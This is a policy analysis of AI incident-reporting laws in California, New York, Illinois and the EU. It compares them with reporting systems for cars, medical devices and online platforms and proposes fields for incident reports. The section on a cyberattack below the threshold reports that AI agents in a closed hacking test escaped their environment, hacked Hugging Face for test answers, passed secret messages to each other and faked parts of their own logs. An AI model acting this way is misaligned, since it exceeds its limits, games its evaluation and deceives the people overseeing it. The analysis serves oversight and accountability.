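This definition covers far more than the state one, since a single death can be enough to qualify. But DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined.

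| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers | Providers |
| What counts | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
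| Required content | Date, reason it qualifies, short statement, whether use was internal | Little more than the date and a brief summary | Date, reason it qualifies, short statement | Set out in a Commission template; first report may be incomplete | Under the code: model, harm, chain of events, response, root cause |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
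| Exempt from public-records law | The whole report | At least trade secrets, under general state law | The whole report | No blanket exemption, but a duty of confidentiality | No blanket exemption, but a duty of confidentiality |
| Public output | Anonymized annual summary, from January 2027 | None before the law takes effect | Anonymized annual summary, from January 2029 | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports |
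| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2026 in the original Act; the Commission proposed a delay | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

The New York dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the 72-hour deadline from the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, gives the start date for Illinois. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for companies, lists the Article 73 deadlines.

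In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the EU's high-risk rules as part of its digital omnibus. The rules would then apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 requires incident reports only for high-risk systems, so the delay would postpone those reports too.

A company's duty to report starts later under these laws than under the Order, so an allegation alone may not produce a report. Under the Order, NHTSA counts an unverified complaint as notice of a crash. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under Article 73, the provider must first establish that its system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did.

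California's penalties are also low. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to report, although smaller frontier developers must also report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas under the Order a carmaker could be fined about $10 million for filing a single report a year late.

### A cyberattack below the threshold

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what happened. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, in a computing environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online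 and then hacked Hugging Face for the answers to the test.

Nobody died or was injured, and the financial loss was limited, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena went through its three conditions:

- **Deception of the developer:** The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but at the time the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide this.
- **Not a test designed to provoke the behavior:** This was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skills in a closed environment and hadn't planned an attack on a real company.
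- **Materially increased catastrophic risk:** This was the hardest to meet, because the incident was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

On August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) said at a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

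More evidence of deception came out after the hearing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported on an investigation that OpenAI had let them carry out. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. This evidence makes the first condition much easier to meet, but not the third.

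The definition is flawed because a developer has to report an incident only if it involved deception and showed increased risk, but outsiders may need the details in the report to judge whether it did either. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks, or expose a safety failure. That would cover many more incidents, though companies would still need guidance on what counts as "unexpected".

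Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, and none of them triggered California's law, SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

It is less clear whether the EU's rules covered such events. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two other incidents involving OpenAI. The company did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package service, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. Outsiders can't tell whether a report on the Australian breach exists.

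### What the confidentiality clauses do

California's law makes every critical safety incident report "exempt from the California Public Records Act". Illinois likewise exempts its reports from its Freedom of Information Act. The exemption covers the whole report, including the date and whether the incident involved internal use.

California's exemption is much broader than the three fields that companies can ask NHTSA to withhold under the Order. The Washington Post won part of its case because NHTSA hadn't shown that disclosure would cause harm. A newspaper that sued for a California incident report couldn't make that argument, because the law exempts the report whether or not disclosure would be harmful.

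The exemption removes the public's right to demand a report but doesn't forbid Cal OES from releasing one. However, the law names only government recipients: the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Even before sharing a report with them, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. CalMatters (2025) notes that lawmakers may therefore receive redacted copies.

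California has stricter disclosure rules for the documents that developers publish themselves, such as their safety frameworks. If a developer redacts one of these, it must generally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries might reveal problems like the one at OpenAI before any harm occurs, but they are even harder for outsiders to see. Cal OES must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and the clause on sharing incident reports with the Legislature doesn't mention the summaries.

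Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" that it has reviewed. Illinois requires a similar report by January 1, 2029, two years after companies there start reporting.

Anonymizing and aggregating the incidents removes much of what an analyst needs. A combined total hides any difference between two software versions, as in the earlier example. California's summary could be even less informative, because the law doesn't require it to break down incidents by type, date or severity.

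In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Anyone can still ask the Commission for a document under the EU's general access rules. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. Requesters can therefore make a public interest argument in the EU that they can't make in California, though Article 78 makes it harder to win.

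Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) allows the EU to share information with non-EU countries under confidentiality agreements. The EU could therefore tell a US regulator about an incident while researchers in both places still could not see the report.

### What exists so far

As of December 2026, most of what has been published under the new AI incident laws is forms and guidance. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for California's reporting portal, invites developers and members of the public to report incidents confidentially but doesn't give the number of reports received.

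California's register of agency reports lists the first annual summary as due on January 1, 2027, under the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The register has a column for a link to each report, which suggests that the public will be able to read the summaries.

The first summary may not contain much. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its reporting thresholds. She added, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." If the summary shows no incidents, readers won't know whether there were none or companies failed to report them.

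Suppose critical incidents happen independently, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of a year with none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. So even with perfect reporting, a count of zero for one year would only be good evidence against an average of more than about three a year, which isn't very reassuring for events that can involve deaths or loss of control.

California is also reviewing which developers the law should cover. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must make recommendations by January 1, 2027, and in doing so must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law applies to a company. That could help outsiders work out which companies should be reporting.

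The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, with a reporting template, in September 2025 and took comments until November 7, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The guidance, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". NHTSA uses the Order in much the same way. The Commission has also published a template for models with systemic risk, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

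New York's rules may change before any reports arrive, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, the office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

California has a similar option, which could distort its annual summary. Cal OES may let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead, and that standard doesn't have to include reporting to California. If several developers switched, the state's count could fall even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The Order's counts changed in much the same way when NHTSA rewrote the triggers in 2025.

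### How the laws meet the six requirements

Outsiders get none of the incident reports covered in the table, and even the authorities will lack some of the information needed to find a systematic failure. The table compares what state laws in California and Illinois require with what model providers should report under the EU's code of practice.

| Requirement | California and Illinois | EU code of practice |
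|---|---|---|
| One record per incident | Corrections are optional | Follow-up reports until the incident is resolved |
| Exposure | Not required | Not required |
| System version | Not required | The model involved |
| Circumstances | A "short and plain statement" | Chain of events and root cause |
| Outcome on a fixed scale | Only the reason the incident qualifies | The harm and who suffered it, but no common scale |
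| Known completeness | No confirmation that a company had nothing to report | No confirmation that a company had nothing to report |

The most surprising gap in the state laws is that they don't require an incident report to name the model involved, though a developer may do so in its statement. California and Illinois both require developers to publish the release date and intended uses of each new frontier model. Without the model's name, even an official might not be able to match an incident report to that information.

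Duplicates will also be a problem for anyone who combines data from several states. California and Illinois require a report of any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, wherever it happens. One incident could therefore appear in both states' summaries and produce reports in New York and the EU. Anonymized totals have no equivalent of NHTSA's Same Incident ID, so nobody could remove the duplicates.

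The EU's reports on high-risk AI systems go to the authority in the country where the incident happened, so a fault that causes one incident in each of five countries may look like an isolated event to each authority. The authorities notify the Commission of serious incidents, so it may be able to see the pattern, but a researcher would have to ask each authority separately.

None of the regimes requires exposure data, such as the number of users or the hours that agents ran, so nobody could use the reports to compare developers' incident rates. One detailed report of an agent escaping its test environment could still justify an investigation.

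*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy and let government bodies verify companies' claims. It concludes that California will need to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. A date and a short statement will rarely be enough.

### Should incident reports be secret?

The strongest reason for keeping reports secret is security. A full report on the Hugging Face attack, filed before anyone had fixed the software flaw, could have helped other attackers if made public. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for the exemption, finding that publishing details from the reports could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident.

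Secrecy may also make companies more candid. A developer that expects its report to become public has a reason to write as little as possible, and SB 53 allows it to write very little. The EU tries to make developers less worried about reporting by stating in its template that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Arnold and Llerena also want clear confidentiality rules, and suggest letting companies anonymize and aggregate some reports so that companies aren't punished for looking hard for problems and finding them.

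Removing names might not keep developers anonymous, because so few companies train frontier models. If a summary described an incident in which agents escaped during an internal hacking test, most people in the industry could probably guess the developer. An agency that wanted to prevent this would have to leave out the details that make the incident useful to study.

But the security argument applies to only part of a report, and often only for a limited time. The date of an incident won't help an attacker, and most of the danger from describing a software flaw passes once everyone affected has fixed it. California's exemption has no time limit and covers harmless details as well as dangerous ones.

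Experience with the Order also weakens the argument about candor. Waymo, Zoox and others write detailed crash narratives knowing that NHTSA will publish them. The comparison is imperfect because a crash on a public road usually leaves witnesses and often a police report. An incident inside an AI company may leave no evidence outside it, so the company has a better chance of keeping it quiet.

Public scrutiny was useful after the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, with asking how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had received and how long OpenAI took to notice the attack. They accept that some information is dangerous to release, but want governments to be able to share reports with the public and with companies that may have the same vulnerability.

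Much of what the public knows about the attack came from OpenAI's choice to disclose it and let outside investigators in. OpenAI also limited that investigation. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the state has since subpoenaed the company. A subpoena can get the attorney general the missing details, but it doesn't give the public a right to see them.

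## What should an AI incident report contain?

The most practical advice on this question comes from researchers who had to clean the Order's files by hand. In its April 2026 comments, IIHS told NHTSA how the files could pass its test of letting a researcher download them, run a program and see usable results. Besides one up-to-date record per crash, monthly mileage by location, standard crash and injury codes, and the SAE level in use just before impact, it asked for:

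- report, incident and vehicle IDs that are never missing and stay the same in every release
- separate codes for remote driving and remote assistance
- coded damage, because "minor damage" in a narrative sometimes meant a scratched bumper and sometimes seemed to mean something like a broken rear windshield
- a code for whether the crash met the five-day or the monthly criteria
- no redaction of entire narratives

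IIHS would keep the narratives because they help find defects. Most of its other requests are for the company to enter a fact once, so that later users don't have to guess it from the text.

### Are NHTSA's objections convincing?

NHTSA declined to collect mileage because doing so would "alter the focus and burdens" of the Order, and said it could obtain mileage or the SAE level during an investigation.

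The burden of reporting mileage looks small for robotaxi companies, which know where their cars drive. If a monthly filing took two hours, the time NHTSA allows for a crash report, the 110 expected companies would spend a total of 2,640 hours a year on it, adding about 14% to the Order's present burden of 19,208 hours. NHTSA's latest changes saved about 12,100 hours. Two hours is probably too low an estimate for carmakers whose cars don't transmit how many miles they drive with driver assistance engaged, so it would make sense to start with ADS vehicles.

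As NHTSA says, it can start looking for a defect without a crash rate, but mileage is useful for that work too. This is presumably why NHTSA demanded monthly mileage figures from Tesla when it investigated FSD in poor visibility. If NHTSA obtains mileage only during investigations, outsiders may never see it.

NHTSA has a better case against some of the more detailed fields. It argued that the burden on companies of reporting signal timing and live congestion data would outweigh the data's value in finding defects. Marsh (2026), in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, wanted crash rates for each combination of four road classes and three weather classes, which would split already small counts twelve ways. Marsh, who runs Robo Shepherd, would also limit safety reports to events that the system contributed to, failed to prevent or could have mitigated. Each company would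 then have to judge its own system's role in an event before deciding whether to report it. NHTSA prefers a broad definition of "crash" that limits these judgments.

The SAE level is different. The company knows it, and can enter it by choosing from a short list.

Commenters also disagreed about minor crashes. IIHS suggested aligning the reporting criteria with what human drivers report to the police, which would greatly reduce the number of reports. AAMVA (2026), the association of US and Canadian motor vehicle administrators, warned that minor failures can be early signs of a systematic defect. As a compromise, IIHS proposed a shorter procedure for less severe crashes if investigators want them reported. That would suit AI in general, where harmless failures are likely to be far more common than serious ones.

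### Existing schemas for AI incidents

A schema is the list of fields in a record and the answers each field allows. The most official one for AI incidents comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 possible fields from four existing frameworks to 29. Only seven are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

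A report can be valid without a date, a country, the name of the system or the name of the company that made it. Countries may make more fields mandatory, and would need to do so before anyone could compare versions.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, groups news reports about the same event into one incident. It offers several sets of labels for harms and causes, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. An analyst who filters by a label will miss every unlabelled incident.

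Sidhu and colleagues also propose their own form. It requires the model's name and version, and reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. An ID links the first report to later ones. The form's list of intended uses includes facial recognition and hiring but has no entry for agents, so reporters would file many agent incidents under "Other".

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would also cover near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it calls for more technical documents than the OECD does, and for reports to state whether the harm can be remedied.

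AI agents carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and payment systems. For incidents involving agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends reporting the exact model and system version, the settings and the tools. Developers would keep complete activity logs for investigators.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe a working catalog they built from public sources. They found 602 candidate events and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. They disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

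| Requirement | OECD framework | AI Incident Database | Sidhu and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record per incident | No linking field | Groups reports by incident | ID links a reporter's updates | Not covered | Written rules for merging |
| Exposure | Four broad levels of deployment | None | None | None | None |
| System version | Optional free text | Not systematically recorded | Mandatory | Exact model and system version | Vendor and target |
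| Circumstances | Optional codes for task and autonomy | Optional labels | Mostly free text | Tools, settings, redacted logs | Codes for trigger, autonomy and who acted |
| Outcome | Five-step severity scale | Optional harm labels | Harm types and number of people affected | Not covered | Whether real harm occurred |
| Known completeness | No | No | No | No | No |

None of them has a usable measure of exposure. The closest is the OECD's "breadth of deployment", which ranges from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. Two chatbots in the broadest category could still differ a thousandfold in how much people use them.

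Public sources can't fill the other gaps. Kumar and colleagues included a field for the agent's access to tools, but the value was unknown in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources gave no outcome for the safeguards. A mandate could require the companies that have this information to report it.

### What optional fields do to a public database

The EU's Digital Services Act already mandates records on a huge scale, requiring online platforms to send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" whenever they restrict a post or an account. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls these statements the most developed example of a record with prescribed content for each decision. They concern moderation decisions, not incidents, and leave out the posts themselves. But every statement is public, so comparisons fail for some reason other than withheld records.

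*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined all 353 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. All eight met the legal requirements, but most left out important optional details. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined 1.58 billion records from the same database, covering March to October 2024, and found that TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn had left every optional field blank.

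Making a field mandatory does not help much if one of the allowed answers is vague. Platforms must choose a reason for each decision, and one choice is "scope of platform service", which covers age limits, nudity, banned goods and more. On average, the platforms used it for about 43% of their records at first and 41% a year later.

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) identifies a related flaw in the 17 main categories. One of them is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", so a platform that bans scams in its terms can truthfully file a scam under either that category or "scams". There is no rule for choosing, so two platforms that remove identical posts could produce entirely different statistics. The paper also reports that a language model sorting the platforms' terms into the categories often disagreed with the human annotator, but the overlap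 visible in the published list is stronger evidence of the flaw.

A specific label can make a pattern easy to find. On September 11, 2024, LinkedIn's records showed a sudden rise in removed comments. LinkedIn had labelled them as harmful to civic discourse or elections, and most were about 45 days old, so *When Transparency Falls Short* could link the rise to that summer's European elections. A spike at Facebook the same month remained unexplained because the records cited only a general section of Meta's terms.

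The database also contains impossible entries. On one day in May 2024, TikTok filed more than 12,000 records that listed posts as moderated before they were published. A simple check at submission could have rejected them.

The Commission introduced standard templates in July 2025, mainly for the platforms' separate summary reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports to use them with 630 million database records and still found problems with consistency and completeness on every platform.

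An AI incident form should require the fields needed for comparison, tell reporters to choose the most specific category that applies, and distinguish "unknown" from "no". Companies would still sometimes choose a vague answer, but the regulator could measure how often each company did.

### From cars to software

A model's name and version are not enough to identify an AI system. The system's behavior also depends on the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and on the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, a May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A report that named only the model would have misled investigators about the cause.

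Companies may not want to publish their prompts, but they could report a hash of each one, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes whenever the text does. Analysts could then see whether two incidents involved the same prompt without reading it.

An incident report should record both the tools an agent could use and those it did use, and both the autonomy its designers intended and the autonomy it had in practice. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of security incidents involving agents that drew on 23 experts, makes both distinctions. For example, an agent might have permission to send payments but only read invoices during the incident. The report should also record whose account the agent was using, because a fault in the agent and an account with too much access need different fixes.

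An incident report should have coded fields for whether anyone was harmed and how the incident came to light. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker caused harm, compared with 2 of the 199 vulnerabilities and threats that surfaced through responsible disclosure. The registry's overall harm rate of 38% therefore mostly reflects its mix of sources. A severity grade is useful for sorting, but the report should also record deaths, injuries, losses and people affected so that analysts can apply their own severity cut-off.

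Pustozerova and colleagues would leave narratives out of standardized reports to protect privacy and use categories broad enough for each to contain several reports. This would protect companies and users but hide failures that nobody foresaw when designing the categories. In the Dallas robotaxi report, "other fixed object" turned out to mean a pothole, which is a good reason to keep a short narrative alongside the categories.

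### Requests, users or agent-hours?

A mile is the same length for every car. AI use has no equivalent unit, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose agents A and B each have 20 incidents in a month:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 million | 1 million |
| Average time per request | 3 minutes | 2 hours |
| Agent-hours | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Incidents per million requests | 2 | 20 |
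| Incidents per million agent-hours | 40 | 10 |

B looks ten times worse per request and four times better per hour. Both rates are correct, since B does much more work for each request. Measuring by agent-hours also has a problem, because an agent's incident rate per hour doubles if faster chips let it do the same work in half the time. If an agent starts 50 helpers, the rules also have to specify whether one hour of work counts as one agent-hour or 51.

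Counting users is no easier. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. That is 1.65 times the country's residents, businesses and average number of foreign tourists combined. Google complained that the Commission had not given precise instructions for the count.

Companies should report requests, users and agent-hours under written counting rules, and split them by system version and type of tool. The split by tool matters because an agent that can only search the web cannot make a wrong payment. The developer of a model that anyone can download may not know how much people use it, so the businesses that run the model would have to supply these figures.

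A single AI incident is also harder to define than a single crash. A crash happens at one place and time, but a bad update can delete files for 300 customers over a week. One developer might report this as one incident and another as 300. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an open problem. Kumar and colleagues count a campaign as one record however many victims it has, which prevents duplicates but gives a small mishap the same weight as a widespread one.

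A form could include an incident ID for each affected customer's case and a fault ID shared by all cases with the same suspected cause. Analysts could then count faults, incidents or both. Developers would sometimes assign the wrong fault ID at first, so the system would need to let them correct it without changing the incident IDs.

### A sample record

In this invented case, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. One night the payment service accepts 212 payments but responds too slowly. The agent treats the payments as failed and sends them all again.

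A coded entry comes from a fixed list or has a fixed format, so a program can count it. An evidence reference identifies a file and its holder without including the file.

| Field | Entry | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Incident ID | INC-4417 | Coded |
| Report version | 2, replaces version 1 | Coded |
| Other report of this incident | R-8831, from the wholesaler | Coded |
| Fault ID | F-192, shared with two other incidents | Coded |
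| Start | October 6, 2026, 02:10 UTC (known) | Coded |
| Detection | October 7, 2026, 09:30 UTC (known), by the customer | Coded |
| End | October 7, 2026, 11:05 UTC (known), payment access removed | Coded |
| Model | M-4, release of September 14, 2026 | Coded |
| Agent software | Version 3.2.1 | Coded |
| System prompt | Hash 7f3a91c2, text held by the developer | Evidence reference |
| Settings | Temperature 0, memory on | Coded |
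| Tools available | Invoices (read), payments (send), email (send) | Coded |
| Tools used | Invoices, payments | Coded |
| Account | Wholesaler's finance account | Coded |
| Intended autonomy | Human approval above $5,000 per payment | Coded |
| Autonomy in practice | No human approval | Coded |
| Trigger | Tool timeout, no attacker | Coded |
| Harm | Actual, financial, one business | Coded |
| Loss | $184,000 paid in error, $9,300 not recovered | Coded |
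| Severity (OECD scale) | Incident | Coded |
| What happened | "The payment service accepted 212 payments but timed out. The agent sent them again." | Free text |
| Suspected cause | "Version 3.2.1 does not check whether a payment went through before retrying." | Free text |
| Activity log | Log 60218, held by the developer until October 2028 | Evidence reference |
| Evidence still needed | Payment service's own log | Evidence reference |

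The final row borrows from *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a framework for insurance claims involving AI that distinguishes the evidence available from the evidence needed. The log entry includes an expiry date because evidence can disappear before anyone notices a problem. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for an attack that someone plants gradually.

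A form of this length is less of a burden than it looks, because the developer's software could fill in many of the coded fields automatically, including the versions, settings, tools and times. People would mainly have to fill in the harm, the cause and the narrative.

Exposure belongs in a separate monthly file because it describes all use of a version, not only the incidents. Suppose this file shows that version 3.2.1 has handled 1.9 million payment tasks and the previous version handled 6 million. All three incidents with fault F-192 happened under 3.2.1. If the two versions were equally likely to fail on each task, the chance of all three happening under 3.2.1 would be (1.9 ÷ 7.9)³, or about 1.4%. Three incidents are too few to estimate the failure rate well, but an outsider would have good reason to ask what changed in version 3.2.1.

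## Who should be allowed to see which parts of a report?

Some parts of the sample record could go on a public website, but others could expose a customer, reveal the developer's prompts or help an attacker. Regulators and companies already control who sees sensitive safety data in several ways. Two of these, publishing reports with redactions and keeping reports inside the agency, have been used longest for medical devices.

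### MAUDE and the reports kept out of it

Each year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives over two million reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that medical devices may have caused, and publishes them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists what anyone can download, including the brand, model and lot number, the narrative, the patient's outcome and the date the manufacturer learned of the event. An outsider can therefore identify the product, read what happened and work out how long the company took to report it.

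FDA removes personal information, trade secrets and the names of the reporter and the hospital. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, each redaction has a code that gives the legal reason for it. The code "(b)(4)" marks trade secrets and confidential business information, and "(b)(6)" marks personal or medical information.

For two decades, however, FDA let the makers of about 100 types of device send many of their reports to a database that only the agency could see. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, former official Larry Kessler explained that about 15 employees were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many nearly identical. FDA therefore allowed companies to list well-known problems in periodic spreadsheets called alternative summary reports.

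Doctors who relied on MAUDE did not know what was missing. After a surgical stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, the public MAUDE database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000.

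KFF Health News uncovered the program by searching public records for passing mentions of reporting exemptions and then questioning FDA for months. The agency estimated that answering one of the outlet's records requests would take 22 months. Robert Califf, who had run FDA until 2017, said he had never heard of the program.

FDA ended the program in June 2019 and released the files, which covered 5.7 million incidents. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counted more than 66,000 stapler malfunctions since 2001. It also found 176 deaths in the files, although companies were supposed to report almost all deaths in MAUDE. Of the 59 deaths that did not belong in the hidden files, only eight appeared to have been revised in later summary reports. FDA said its standard practice was to contact the manufacturer about such entries. The agency began a review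 of stapler safety soon after the first article, and by October 2021 it had moved staplers to a category with closer oversight.

Device makers can still summarize malfunctions, but the summaries are public. Makers of 87% of device types can now combine malfunctions in one MAUDE report, so a single row may stand for 156 events. To get the right total, an analyst has to add up the field for the number of events summarized rather than count rows. California's planned summaries of AI incidents will be harder to question because they won't name the companies.

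In March 2026, FDA launched a system to replace MAUDE and its other databases, with device reports due to move by the end of May. FDA expects fewer records requests because it will publish reports in real time. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note to companies, the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the new system to offer charts and device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE's search covers ten years. The firm also warns that easier access will lead to more misreadings.

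### What outsiders found about AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 MAUDE reports on AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. These two products may be no worse than the others, since MAUDE has no data on how much each device is used and their makers may report more diligently.

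All 943 reports left out where the event happened, and 32% left out the date. Two were coded as deaths, but neither narrative indicated that the device was responsible. Readers could catch those errors because FDA had published the narratives.

They can also check the researchers' work. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their own table the four most-reported product codes account for only 82%. The team published its data and code, so anyone can try to resolve the discrepancy.

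Publishing reports does not make up for a form that omits important details. MAUDE's device file has fields for model, catalog and lot numbers, but none for the software version. It also has no code for AI, and *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes searching regulators' databases for AI devices as "highly burdensome".

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) matched 903 AI devices with MAUDE reports and with safety notices from 18 European countries. Companies had recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, but only 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither. The public records therefore seem to help identify recalled devices, though a safety notice often announces a corrective action, so it is not independent of a recall. Those 22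 devices were about half of the 43 recalled, and someone watching only these two sources would have missed them, unless the researchers' search by device name failed to find some reports.

Journalists have used MAUDE too. Reported malfunctions of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, rose from eight to 100 after its maker added AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*. The system's current owner told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. Outsiders can't calculate a malfunction rate without the number of operations, but they can name the product and ask about the reports.

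### Vetted researchers in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data that regulators would not publish. It covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, and the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. Researchers must belong to an independent scientific institution and have no commercial ties, according to *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* (2025), a notice from the Polish regulator UKE. They can in principle work anywhere in the world (*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*).

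A request goes through several steps:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, either at home or in the country where the platform is based.
2. The regulator in the platform's country decides. For many large platforms, that is Ireland's.
3. The regulator sends an approved request to the platform. Under Article 40, the platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it lacks the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.
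4. The researcher receives the data under conditions that protect it.

The detailed rules took effect in late October 2025. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team requested TikTok data on paid political content on the day the portal opened. Romania's 2024 presidential election had prompted the request. In February 2026, the Irish regulator rejected it on five of seven criteria. Some reasons concerned real safeguards, such as data security, but the team also failed to prove that its members were researchers because its documents were in a language the Irish regulator doesn't officially use.

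Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and accept that such sensitive data need strict safeguards. They advise treating a request as a legal application by the whole university, with help from its lawyers and security staff, which few small research groups could manage.

A European Commission official said that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 20, 2026, and that none had obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). The Commission had met platforms the day before to prepare for the first requests. The system had therefore produced no findings after nearly seven months.

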